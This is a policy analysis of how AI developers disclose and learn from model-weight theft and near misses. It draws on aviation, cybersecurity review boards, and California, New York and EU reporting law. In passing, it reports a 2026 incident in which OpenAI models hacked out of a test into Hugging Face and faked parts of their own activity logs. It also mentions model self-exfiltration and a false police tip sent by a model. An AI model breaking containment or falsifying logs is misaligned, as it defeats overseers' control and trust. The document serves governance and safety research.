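| OpenAI's internal forum, early 2023 | Details of staff discussions about AI designs | July 2024, from The New York Times |
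| Meta's LLaMA, March 2023 | Complete weights | Within days |
| A Mistral model, January 2024 | A compressed copy of the weights | Within days |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model, with no sign that weights were taken | About two weeks later, from Bloomberg |

No developer is publicly known to have changed how it protects its weights because of any of these cases at another company. Some may have, since companies rarely explain why they adopt a security measure. But competitors could also plausibly think that each case didn't apply to them.

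Complete weights got out in only two cases, LLaMA and the Mistral model. Meta had given LLaMA to approved researchers, and somebody posted a download link on a public message board about a week later. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer that had early access. A developer that never gives its weights to researchers or customers could reasonably think it had already prevented this kind of leak. Four months after the LLaMA leak, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download. Meta had commercial reasons to do this, so the leak may have had little to do with it.

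An intruder got into a forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work but, according to The New York Times, not into the systems where the company built and stored its models. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They didn't tell the public or the FBI, because the intruder had taken no customer information and they believed the intruder was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher, wrote to the board afterward that OpenAI wasn't doing enough to stop foreign governments from stealing its secrets. Other developers had no public account of the breach for more than a year. By then, any technical clues for finding the same intruder in their own systems would probably have been useless.

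The Google case is the most serious legally. In January 2026, a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied text from confidential files into a notes program on a company laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal account. This method works well for documents but would not work for terabytes of weights. Other developers could use the case to learn about insiders who want to avoid detection, but a limit on large outgoing transfers would not have stopped Ding.

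Bloomberg reported that a small group had used Mythos through a contractor's environment while Anthropic was offering the model only to selected organizations. Anthropic said that it was investigating and had no evidence that its own systems were affected. The group could ask the model questions but couldn't copy it.

Access by outside partners is the most common factor in these incidents. The LLaMA, Mistral and Mythos cases and the tests at Irregular all involved people or companies to which the developer had chosen to give access. Other developers can learn from this even if they use different software or face different attackers. They can list every outside company that can reach their models and check what each one could copy.

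### Days to search, years to rebuild

The quick response in July depended on conditions that might not hold after a weight theft. Anthropic had the transcripts, knew what to look for and could search them without interrupting its business. If it had kept them for only 60 days, it couldn't have found the April incidents. OpenAI had also already disclosed an incident of its own, which made it less embarrassing for Anthropic to admit to something similar. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, Nolan notes, which gave them reasons both to look responsible and to keep quiet.

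A developer that hears how thieves took a competitor's weights could search its own logs for traces of the same method. Within a few days, it might also replace passwords, disconnect a supplier and remove unneeded accounts. Finding no traces would not rule out a theft, however, because a careful spy may have used another method or deleted the evidence.

Stronger protection takes much longer. If each of Anthropic's 150 engineers spent three months on the spring effort, the total would be more than 37 person-years, not counting the researchers who joined them or the products the company postponed. Even after that, Anthropic conceded in August that it couldn't stop the most capable state attackers, and the slowest work, on facilities and hardware supply chains, would still take years. No developer's announcement since July shows that a competitor's incident led to work on that scale.

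The summer's incidents were also unusually hard to keep secret. The developers' models had entered other organizations' systems, so the developers had to tell someone outside, and Hugging Face had already gone public. Weight theft harms the developer but leaves no outside victim to notify. The closest precedent for such a theft is the intrusion into OpenAI's forum, which competitors could read about only after a newspaper found out.

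## Are incidents reported in a form that others can use?

A developer whose model weights are stolen, or nearly stolen, can usually keep quiet about it. If it discloses the incident, it may say only that someone gained unauthorized access to a limited number of systems, which it has since secured. That might reassure customers, but other developers can't use it to check their own systems.

A useful report lets a security engineer at another company find out within a day or so whether the same incident could happen there. It explains how the intruder got in, which controls should have stopped them at each step, and why those controls failed. It also records whether an alarm ended the intrusion or the intruder lost interest, what the company repaired, and whether anyone has tested the repairs.

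An incident report that others can use mostly lists the company's own mistakes, so few companies would publish one without a reason. Aviation has been unusually successful at getting such reports.

### How aviation gets people to talk

The crash of TWA Flight 514 might not have happened if TWA's pilots had heard about United's near miss. After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began inviting pilots to report their mistakes, but pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA took over as a neutral party in 1976 and has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System ever since.

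Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and descends too low. The pilot sends NASA a form, and analysts may phone for more details. NASA then stamps the part of the form that has the pilot's name on it and returns it as proof of filing. The analysts remove anything else that could identify the pilot and add the account to a public database. If the account reveals a hazard that others could face, they alert whoever can fix it.

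The pilot also gets limited immunity. FAA rules forbid the agency to use the form against the pilot, unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake some other way, it can still record a violation, but it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot filed within ten days, didn't act deliberately and had no violation in the previous five years. Pilots therefore have a reason to report even mistakes that the FAA might never notice. NASA has received more than two million reports, including about 100,000 a year in recent years.

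Nobody knows how many crashes these reports have prevented. Because filing is voluntary, the number of reports about a problem doesn't show how common it is. The FAA says a broader effort, in which airlines and officials study safety data together, helped cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83 percent between 1998 and 2008. New aircraft and new rules also contributed.

Collecting data also doesn't help if nobody acts on it. In January 2025, an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators then found 15,214 occasions in a little over three years when a helicopter and a commercial plane there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. The FAA had the data but had not moved the helicopter route.

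Those investigators worked for the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which has been independent of the transport regulators since 1975. The NTSB can demand evidence, but it can't fine anyone or write rules. Airlines and manufacturers send technical experts to its investigations but can't send lawyers. People suing over a crash can't use the board's final report as evidence, though they can use the facts its investigators collected. The Department of Transportation has 90 days to reply in writing to each recommendation the board sends it. By the board's own count, recipients have acted on more than 80 percent of its recommendations.

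With only six developers, a similar system for AI would have to rely more on limited immunity than on anonymity. Independent investigation may be the better part to copy first, because it doesn't need anonymity and it suits rare, serious events.

### Attempts to copy it in cybersecurity

In *That Was Close!* (2017), Bair, Bellovin, Manley, Reid and Shostack proposed a Cyber Safety Reporting System modeled on the one NASA runs for aviation. They focused on near misses, which companies keep quiet about because they fear lawsuits and regulators. Near misses seem a sensible place to start, because a company that has harmed nobody has less to be sued over. Nobody has yet built such a system on anything like aviation's scale.

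Knake, Shostack and Wheeler ran a series of workshops on the same idea and published *Learning from Cyber Incidents* in 2021. They concluded that a company's own investigation can't replace an independent one, and that investigators should separate fact-finding from assigning fault. They also expected that companies wouldn't cooperate fully with an investigation board if cooperation were voluntary, so the board would probably need the power to demand evidence.

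By then the US government had decided to create a board, but without that power. The Cyber Safety Review Board started work in 2022, with members from federal agencies and private companies, and completed three reviews.

The most relevant to model weights is its 2024 review of a breach at Microsoft. Hackers linked to China had obtained one of Microsoft's digital signing keys and used it to forge logins to email accounts at 22 organizations, including the State and Commerce Departments. Like weights, a signing key is a secret that a thief can copy without disturbing the original. Microsoft didn't notice the intrusion until the State Department did. (Unlike weights, the key stopped working once Microsoft canceled it.)

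The board found that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft still didn't know how the hackers got the key. Microsoft had published a likely explanation in September 2023 and corrected it the following March, after the board repeatedly asked about it. Without an outside investigator, other companies might still be defending against a method of theft that Microsoft had no evidence for.

Microsoft promised to carry out every recommendation that applied to it and tied part of its executives' pay to security. The board deserves only some of the credit, since Microsoft had begun a security overhaul five months before the review came out and had discovered a separate Russian intrusion during those months. The effect of the board's other reviews is just as hard to isolate. In 2023, it studied Lapsus$, a loose group of mostly young hackers who often talked phone companies and help desks into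 giving them access. The board called for stronger protection against criminals who take over people's phone numbers. Regulators adopted such rules three months later, but they had already proposed them in 2021.

In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the Cyber Safety Review Board. The board was then investigating how Chinese state hackers had got into AT&T, Verizon and other phone companies, and it never published its findings. An administration can end the board without Congress because an executive order created it, whereas only Congress can abolish the National Transportation Safety Board, which it set up by law.

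### What the law requires of AI developers

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Under the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), "unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" of a frontier model counts as one only if it "results in death or bodily injury."

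That condition excludes most of what this report covers. If a spy copies a developer's weights and uses them in secret, the developer won't know of anyone who was hurt. If someone later used the stolen model to help build a weapon, the developer might never connect the weapon to the theft. A decisive theft could therefore happen in California without triggering the duty to report it.

The law has no category for near misses either. To address opponents' concerns, lawmakers narrowed some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm," according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

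A developer that has to report an incident fills in a state form with the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. The developer doesn't have to explain which controls failed or how it repaired them. The state exempts the reports from public-records requests, and from January 2027 it must publish an anonymized summary every year. Because the reporting threshold is so high, these summaries may cover few incidents.

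New York's law takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley, says incidents must be reported within 72 hours. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* says the law covers events that give "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm," including harm from the "compromise or release of model weights." A theft could qualify before anyone was hurt, and so could some near misses. But this summary appears to describe the law as first signed. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that an amendment has since brought the law closer to California's, so it may cover fewer events than the summary suggests.

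The European Union comes closest to covering theft directly. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. The Act defines these mainly by their results, such as death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. A code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, adds a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, including "(self-)exfiltration" of model weights, a term that also covers a model copying itself out.

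A lawyer could still argue that a quiet theft with no known victim falls outside the Act's own definition. That argument would be awkward for a company that has signed the code, as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have. Meta declined to sign when the code came out in 2025.

The code also asks for a much fuller report than California does, including the chain of events, the root cause and what the developer did about it. A developer reporting a serious incident should include related patterns it has noticed, such as data on near misses, but it doesn't have to report near misses if no serious incident occurs.

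| Rules | Weights stolen, nobody known to be hurt | Near misses | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Not reportable | Not covered | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk |
| New York, as first signed | Reportable if it shows an increased risk of critical harm | Some, by the same test | 72 hours |
| EU code of practice | Probably reportable | Only alongside a serious incident | 5 days for stolen weights |

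California's 15-day reporting deadline starts when the developer discovers an incident, so it gives developers no reason to look for incidents, and one with poor monitoring could comply by never finding any. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September, and the police were informed in early October. Most of the delay came before Anthropic detected the tip, when a deadline like California's would not yet have started.

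### Why the Hugging Face break-in didn't count

California officials decided that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face incident. Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services testified at an August 10 hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold," according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later added that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable."

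Most of this is clear from the law's text. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below the $1 billion that the law treats as catastrophic. The category for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls is harder to apply. METR found that OpenAI's models had faked parts of their own activity logs, which seems to fit. But the law excludes deception during "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and requires evidence that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

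OpenAI had designed its test to bring out hacking, not to see whether models would deceive OpenAI, so one could reasonably argue that the exception didn't apply. The state might still have found too little evidence of catastrophic risk. The law needs clearer wording, because it leaves this question open for the best-known AI incident of the year.

Because no agency was required to investigate, OpenAI could set the limits of the outside review. Mission Local reports that METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI had seen irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or how well it had investigated and repaired the problem. Their report was useful on how the models behaved, but another company's security team would have learned more from the assessments they agreed not to make.

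### What people want to change

*OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company made this request in August, although it had opposed the law. *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026) describes a voluntary framework, introduced on September 16, for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which OpenAI's models misbehave. The company also published six such cases. That is more than most developers have done, but OpenAI can relax a voluntary framework when a disclosure would hurt the company, and this one covers misbehaving models, not stolen ones.

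The most complete proposal is GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a brief that the AI governance think tank published in September 2026. It recommends that policymakers:

1. extend mandatory reporting to near misses
2. cover incidents during training, testing and internal use
3. require independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. require more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to whoever is responsible for it
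5. specify which data developers must preserve
6. try out safe harbors, which limit the legal consequences for companies that report early and candidly
7. make developers plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry

GovAI wrote these recommendations with misbehaving models in mind, but most would help as much with theft. Anthropic could find its April incidents only because it still had the records, and investigators of a theft would need records going back much further. The first recommendation would help only if lawmakers defined a near miss to include a human intruder who almost reached the weights.

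The US government's latest guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), sets out ten voluntary practices ("super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI). The last three are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The guidance defines a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or security. It defines a near miss as an event that wasn't a control incident but "presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one.

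A spy who gets partway to stealing the weights fits neither definition, because a person is directing the attack. The agencies leave such cases to ordinary cybersecurity guidance. They tell developers to watch for ways an agent could copy model weights, and a model that tried to copy its own weights out would presumably count. Developers could apply the near-miss definition to human intruders with little change.

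Reporting to the government may not stay voluntary. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. Hoefer reports that at its first formal meeting in October, the Force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing the disclosure process. The Force also warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated," according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Because breaches and hacks are within the Force's remit, the process could cover attempted weight theft, which the guidance doesn't. Whether other developers would hear about an attempt depends on what the government does with the report.

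Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, has proposed a pilot, inspired by aviation, in which interested countries would agree on categories of incident and test ways to exchange information securely (AsiaOne, *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety*, 2026). Wong said that businesses and governments using AI also see near misses that nobody is required to report. The pilot seems promising for incidents in which models misbehave. Sharing reports about weight security would be harder, because a government that received them might want the weights for itself.

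The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies want to launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. The body could require members to report incidents on a decent standard form. But it couldn't demand evidence from a developer that refused to join, or protect anyone from a lawsuit.

### What a report can cost

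A detailed incident report, like a red team's, can help the next attacker, and a state's collection of them would be well worth stealing.

Tiered access to incident reports would solve much of this problem. Within days, other developers could receive a short instruction, such as to check a certain supplier's accounts. Once the victim had made its repairs, they could learn how the attack worked and which controls failed. The public could get a general account some months later, and only the investigators would see the full record. Investigators would also need the power to warn others sooner if the same attackers might already be inside a second company's systems.

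Companies may worry more about lawsuits. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general blames the Hugging Face break-in on a lack of safeguards. OpenAI's unusually frank technical report described several warnings that its staff had missed, and the state's lawyers are unlikely to ignore it. The suit may well be justified, but it also gives other developers' lawyers a reason to recommend shorter incident reports.

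To see how strong that incentive could be, suppose a developer finds that its weights sat on an exposed server for a weekend, and expects that reporting this would cost it $5 million in lawsuits and penalties. If the exposure has a 10 percent chance of becoming known anyway, silence is cheaper unless getting caught would cost more than $50 million. If the chance is 2 percent, that threshold rises to $250 million. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million, and the law doesn't require developers to report such an exposure.

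A safe harbor that cut the cost of reporting to $500,000 would lower those figures substantially, to $5 million and $25 million, but both would still exceed a $1 million penalty. Lawmakers would also have to raise the penalty for hiding an incident or make discovery more likely, for example by protecting employees who speak up. SB 53 already protects some of these employees.

Aviation's safe harbor protects the report and forgives honest mistakes, but the FAA can still punish a pilot who broke the rules on purpose. A safe harbor for AI developers could likewise keep a prompt and complete report out of court while still letting plaintiffs prove negligence from other evidence. It shouldn't cover a developer that reports an incident only after a journalist asks about it.

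The politics of AI liability are unsettled. *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports that in September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent rejected the idea that government should be a "liability shield" for AI companies. Since then, the Super Intelligence Force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. These positions could be compatible, since a company could get credit for reporting and still pay for the harm it did. But a federal agency's promise of leniency would bind only that agency. California and private plaintiffs could still sue unless Congress passed a law like the one that keeps the NTSB's reports out of court.

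Even complete immunity wouldn't prevent reporting from becoming routine paperwork. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* warns that SB 53's duties could become "a mere administrative formality," and points to the quarterly risk summaries that large developers must file even when nothing has changed. The Washington collision is a more serious example, because the FAA had good data and it didn't prevent the deaths.

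Requiring developers to respond is probably the best protection against this. When investigators identify a weakness at one developer, the others could have 30 days to tell the investigators whether they have the same weakness and, if so, when they will fix it. The report would have achieved its purpose if five developers replied that they had already checked, and even if none replied, the investigators would know which ones to contact.

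## Would a minor breach lead to better weight security in time?

Developers could share better incident reports and run harder red-team exercises now, but many may not do so until something frightens them. One hope is that the first scare will be minor, with an intruder getting close to the weights but failing to take them. *Preparing for a warning shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that early writers on AI safety often assumed no meaningful warning would come before a catastrophe, and argues that this assumption now looks weaker. The post is about misbehaving models, but someone could reasonably hope for a similar warning before weights are stolen.

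For a minor breach to prevent a decisive theft, five things have to happen:

1. Someone notices the breach.
2. Other developers hear about it.
3. Managers take it as a sign of a larger danger.
4. They pay for controls that would stop a more capable thief, and not only a repeat of the same breach.
5. They finish building those controls before the more capable thief succeeds.

If each step has a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has a 17 percent chance of being completed. At 90 percent per step, the chance is 59 percent. These numbers are illustrative. A developer may also get more than one warning, and five independent warnings with a 17 percent chance each would have about a 60 percent chance of producing at least one success. But if managers ignore the first warning for a reason that still holds when the next one arrives, the warnings aren't independent.

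### Noticing the breach and telling others

*Close Calls in Cyberspace* (Van Steen, Wolbers and Del-Real, 2026) cites IBM's estimate that companies take an average of 181 days to discover a data breach and another 60 to resolve it. That average leaves out breaches that nobody discovers, so the true delay is longer. If an intrusion sets off an alarm, a developer can learn of it the same day, but only that developer will know about it.

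That kind of silence has cost banks money. In January 2015, thieves stole about $12 million from Banco del Austro in Ecuador through SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. Later that year, a Vietnamese bank stopped a similar attempt. Neither case became public until May 2016, three months after thieves had used fraudulent SWIFT messages to try to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank.

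The thieves in the Bangladesh case got away with $81 million. An employee at Deutsche Bank noticed that a payment instruction misspelled "foundation" as "fandation" and asked about it, which van Steen and colleagues credit with preventing further losses of $850 million to $870 million. SWIFT then drew up mandatory security controls and told every customer to report by the end of 2017 whether it met them. SWIFT could do this because every bank needed its network. No organization has that much power over AI developers, though a large cloud company might come close.

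### "The defenses held"

If the news does get out, managers have to decide whether the event shows that thieves are dangerous or that the defenses work. Psychologists have found that people tend to choose the second, more comforting interpretation.

In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions ended in success, a near miss or failure. Managers who had a near miss got ratings similar to those of managers who succeeded, while managers who failed got significantly different ratings. The participants were judging managers by outcomes that were partly due to luck.

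In another experiment, students ran a simulated Mars rover and had to choose whether to drive through a storm that had a 40 percent chance of wrecking its wheels. Dillon and Tinsley told one group that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed. Three quarters of that group chose to drive, compared with 13 percent of the others, according to a 2011 *Harvard Business Review* article by Tinsley, Dillon and Peter Madsen. Both groups knew that the risk was 40 percent, but these near misses made it feel less dangerous. A security team that gives its board an accurate probability may therefore still not get the reaction it expects.

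People's response to a near miss also depends on how it is described. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) studied decisions about evacuating a house before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water. People who saw an earlier near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimated the danger and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect. On PreventionWeb, the researchers call the first reading "resilient" and the second "vulnerable".

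Security teams choose between these readings whenever they write a report. A reader of *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (Schneier, 2015), which discusses this research, suggested two ways to ask for a budget. A team could say that attackers had probed its systems 10,000 times without a breach, or that it had detected 10,000 probes and attackers would find a weakness if they hadn't already.

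It's less clear that a frightening description makes people more careful than they were before. The risk-communication consultant Peter Sandman (2014) reads the experiments as showing that people told about a vulnerable near miss take about as many precautions as people told nothing. In *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, Dillon and Tinsley (2015) similarly found that people took fewer precautions against hurricanes after hearing about a near miss that did no harm than after hearing about one with obvious damage, or about none at all. If this carries over to companies, hearing about some near misses at other developers would make them less careful, and a carefully worded report might only cancel the false comfort.

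Expertise doesn't seem to protect people from the sense of security that near misses can produce. Occupational Health & Safety's *Study Finds Disaster Near-Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* (2011) covers research that found this effect in professional risk experts as well as the general public. But in *Heuristics and biases in cyber security dilemmas*, Rosoff, Cui and John (2013) found that people in a computer security experiment chose safer options after a near miss if the choices were described in terms of what they could gain.

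Investors also reward near misses. *Does Ransomware Make Investors "WannaCry"?* (Schuetz, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that US companies' share prices fell by 4.40 percent after ransomware disrupted their operations, but rose by 2.87 percent after they narrowly avoided disruption. Some of that rise may be sensible, because stopping an attack is evidence of competence. But after such a rise, an executive is unlikely to tell the board that the company got lucky.

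#### When comfort is reasonable

Sandman also explains why two sensible people can disagree about the same near miss. A safety professional who knows roughly how many near misses there are for each accident will see more near misses as a sign of more danger. Someone who doesn't know that ratio can reasonably see each harmless near miss as evidence that accidents are rare.

An AI developer is in the second person's position, because nobody knows how many intruders come close to taking the weights for each one who succeeds. As in the earlier worked example, how reassuring a near miss should be depends on why the intruder left.

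Van Steen and colleagues distinguish active near misses, in which a person or system does something to stop an attack, from passive ones, in which a person or system just doesn't help it along. A developer learns something good about its staff if an engineer reports a bait email, but if the engineer was on vacation and never opened it, the developer learns only that the email got through. The evidence from the Bangladesh case is mixed, because an alert employee caught the thieves but might not have if the thieves hadn't misspelled a word.

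### What makes institutions respond

A warning can also cause widespread alarm without changing policy. The political scientist Thomas Birkland studied why in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a potential *focusing event* as one that is sudden, fairly rare, and harmful or suggestive of greater harm to come, that affects a particular place or group, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. He found that such events did more to change policy where an organized group of experts or advocates already had proposals to push. Earthquake policy had such a group, but hurricane policy had much less of one.

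A near theft of weights fits this definition poorly. The developer would know about it long before the public, nobody would be visibly hurt, and the intrusion might have gone on for months. The Hugging Face break-in fits much better because it had an outside victim and most people heard about it in the same week. Digital Spirits' *What Makes a Warning Shot?* points out that little about that incident was new and asks why people took notice. Having a victim that went public was probably a large part of the reason.

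#### Three Mile Island

The American nuclear industry responded to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) that December. INPO sends experienced staff from other plants to inspect each plant and shares the results with its managers but not with the public. Insurers have used INPO's ratings when setting premiums. The companies had a strong reason to cooperate, because another serious accident at any plant could have led to all plants being shut down (hence the title of the sociologist Joseph Rees's 1994 book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other*).

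According to Sandman, industry spokespeople said the accident showed how safe nuclear power is, since very little radiation escaped and nobody died. They were publicly describing a resilient near miss while their companies built an institution to prevent another accident. So an AI developer's reassuring statement after an incident is weak evidence that it plans to do nothing.

However, Three Mile Island was a major accident that ruined a nearly new reactor and cost about $1 billion to clean up. A similar valve failure at Davis-Besse in 1977 did little damage and led to no such reform. For an AI developer, a comparable loss might be the theft of an older model that is still worth a lot of money, which is a bigger loss than most people have in mind when they hope for a warning shot.

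#### SolarWinds

In December 2020, FireEye traced the theft of its red-team tools to malicious code that hackers had hidden in updates to network software made by SolarWinds. Up to 18,000 organizations had installed the updates, and the hackers had broken further into the networks of about nine US federal agencies. The US government blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

President Biden signed an executive order on cybersecurity five months later, days after a ransomware attack had shut down a major fuel pipeline. The order gave agencies 180 days to adopt multi-factor authentication and encryption, and required them to keep better records of activity on their networks. It also created the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was supposed to review SolarWinds first but never did.

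Carrying out the order took much longer than writing it. Keeping records is a fairly ordinary control, yet the Government Accountability Office found that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the August 2023 deadline for meeting the new standard for records. That deadline came more than two and a half years after the discovery.

#### The Office of Personnel Management

The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which held the background files of people who had applied for security clearances, had more warning than most organizations. Its inspector general had been reporting serious weaknesses since 2007. In March 2014, OPM learned that hackers had broken in and copied manuals describing its systems. It watched them for two months and then expelled them. About three weeks before the expulsion, another intruder had entered with a contractor's password.

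OPM found that intruder in April 2015. By then, hackers had copied background files on 21.5 million people, along with 5.6 million sets of fingerprints. Like weights, these secrets can't be replaced after a theft. A congressional investigation concluded in 2016 that OPM could have prevented or greatly limited the loss by putting basic controls in place when it first learned that hackers were after its data.

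After the larger theft, federal civilian agencies raised their use of strong authentication from 42 percent to 72 percent in less than two months, in a "sprint" that began in June 2015. A presidential directive had called for strong authentication in 2004. The agencies could evidently have done this earlier, but the minor breach at OPM hadn't led them to.

### The case that warnings change little

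Soares (2022), in *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much*, uses the COVID-19 pandemic as a test case. The pandemic killed millions of people, cost trillions of dollars and drew attention to laboratories that make viruses more dangerous to study them. Governments pay for much of that research and few companies profit from it, so it should have been easy to restrict, but governments hadn't banned it. Soares concludes that they are even less likely to coordinate on AI, where far more money is at stake. A reader of the post noticed that one group campaigning for pandemic prevention had put its operations on hold by October 2022.

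Governments have done somewhat more since Soares wrote. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a pause in US federal funding for the most dangerous research of this kind. But that was more than five years after the pandemic began, which would be very slow for a developer trying to secure its weights before they are stolen.

People who expect warnings to matter can reply that nobody agreed on what the pandemic was a warning about, since scientists still dispute whether the virus came from a laboratory. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that past warning shots in AI failed partly because even experts disagreed about what was happening. Its author describes taking short AI timelines more seriously as soon as they saw a computer talk, having already spent years working out what such an event would mean. This resembles Birkland's finding about earthquakes, where experts had already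 written their proposals.

Soares also asked for much more than weight security requires. Stopping a line of research takes agreement among governments, but a company can decide on its own to protect its property. Soares's pessimism therefore seems too strong for measures such as cutting the number of people who can read the weights, but about right for anything that needs new hardware, government testers or cooperation between several countries. A near theft by a foreign state could even make matters worse if it convinced governments that the weights were worth racing for.

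### How long the building takes

As a rough planning assumption, a developer needs one year to reach SL3, two and a half to reach SL4 and five to reach SL5, though the last figure may be optimistic. Gekker and colleagues' top ten priorities by importance include a tamper-resistant hardware module to hold weights and special hardware to protect them while a model runs. The module is something to "design and build", so a board frightened by a breach couldn't simply buy one.

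The table shows the chance that the developer gets through the building period without a decisive theft, at two illustrative rates.

| Target | Years to build | 0.1 thefts a year | 0.3 thefts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL3 | 1 | 90% | 74% |
| SL4 | 2.5 | 78% | 47% |
| SL5 | 5 | 61% | 22% |

At 0.03 thefts a year, the estimate in the earlier worked example, the developer would have an 86 percent chance of avoiding a theft even over the five years. So the argument for waiting depends heavily on a rate that nobody knows. The table also slightly overstates the risk, because each finished control gives some protection before the whole project is done. But reaching SL3 would do little to lower the rate if most of the danger comes from intelligence services.

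The developer also needs time to discover the breach and decide how to respond. If discovery takes 181 days and the decision takes another five months, as it did at the White House after SolarWinds, the developer starts building almost 11 months after the breach. Its chance of reaching SL4 in time then falls from 78 to 71 percent at the lower rate, and from 47 to 36 percent at the higher one.

The public has worse odds than any one developer, because a theft from any developer puts it at risk. If six developers each average 0.1 thefts a year, the chance that none of them suffers a theft is 55 percent over one year, 22 percent over two and a half years, and 5 percent over five years.

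### When the breach helps the thief

A minor breach can help attackers steal the weights sooner as well as warn the defenders, and these calculations include only the warning. For example, the manuals that hackers copied from OPM in 2014 would have been useful to anyone planning to break in again.

LastPass, which stores people's passwords, had even less time between its minor breach and its serious one. In August 2022, it announced that an intruder had taken source code and technical information but no customer data. In September, it said the intrusion had lasted four days and was over. But by then the intruder was using the stolen information to reach the company's backups, and copied customers' encrypted password vaults. LastPass later said the second attack began the day the first one ended.

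An intruder who has come close to a developer's weights may know where they are, who has access to them and which alarms went off. If the intrusion is publicized, other thieves may also decide that an attempt is worth making.

Suppose a developer faces an average of 0.1 thefts a year and would reach SL4 in five years without any scare. If SL4 would stop further thefts, the developer has a 61 percent chance of getting there without a theft. Now suppose a minor breach persuades it to finish in three years, but what the intruder learned doubles the rate to 0.2 until then. Its chance falls to 55 percent, so the breach has made things worse even though the developer responded well. If the rate rises only to 0.15, the chance improves to 64 percent.

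A breach at another company is therefore a much better warning than a developer's own, because it reveals less about the developer's systems, except where both companies use the same supplier. After its own near miss, a developer should assume that the intruder recorded what they learned, and should move the weights or change the controls around them before starting on a longer-term plan.

### What the 2026 incidents have done for weight security

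People quickly recognized the Hugging Face break-in as a warning. The day after OpenAI's disclosure, Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) asked whether the incident would lead to regulation. It may have seemed less remarkable inside OpenAI. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 25*, quotes an employee who told TIME that from outside the incident felt like a big warning shot, but that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while".

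Developers mostly responded to the danger the story described, by making it harder for models to escape test environments. This was reasonable, but containing a model may do nothing to stop an employee from taking a bribe. Klonick (2026), in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, argues that self-serving hype about the incident steers regulators toward the wrong fixes.

Developers have also been hiring from US intelligence agencies and tightening office security. Constantin (2026), citing the Financial Times in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, reports that OpenAI has recruited from the CIA and installed turnstiles and "tented spaces" in its offices. Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve monitoring its own staff. At Meta, even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit the building where its Superintelligence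 Lab works.

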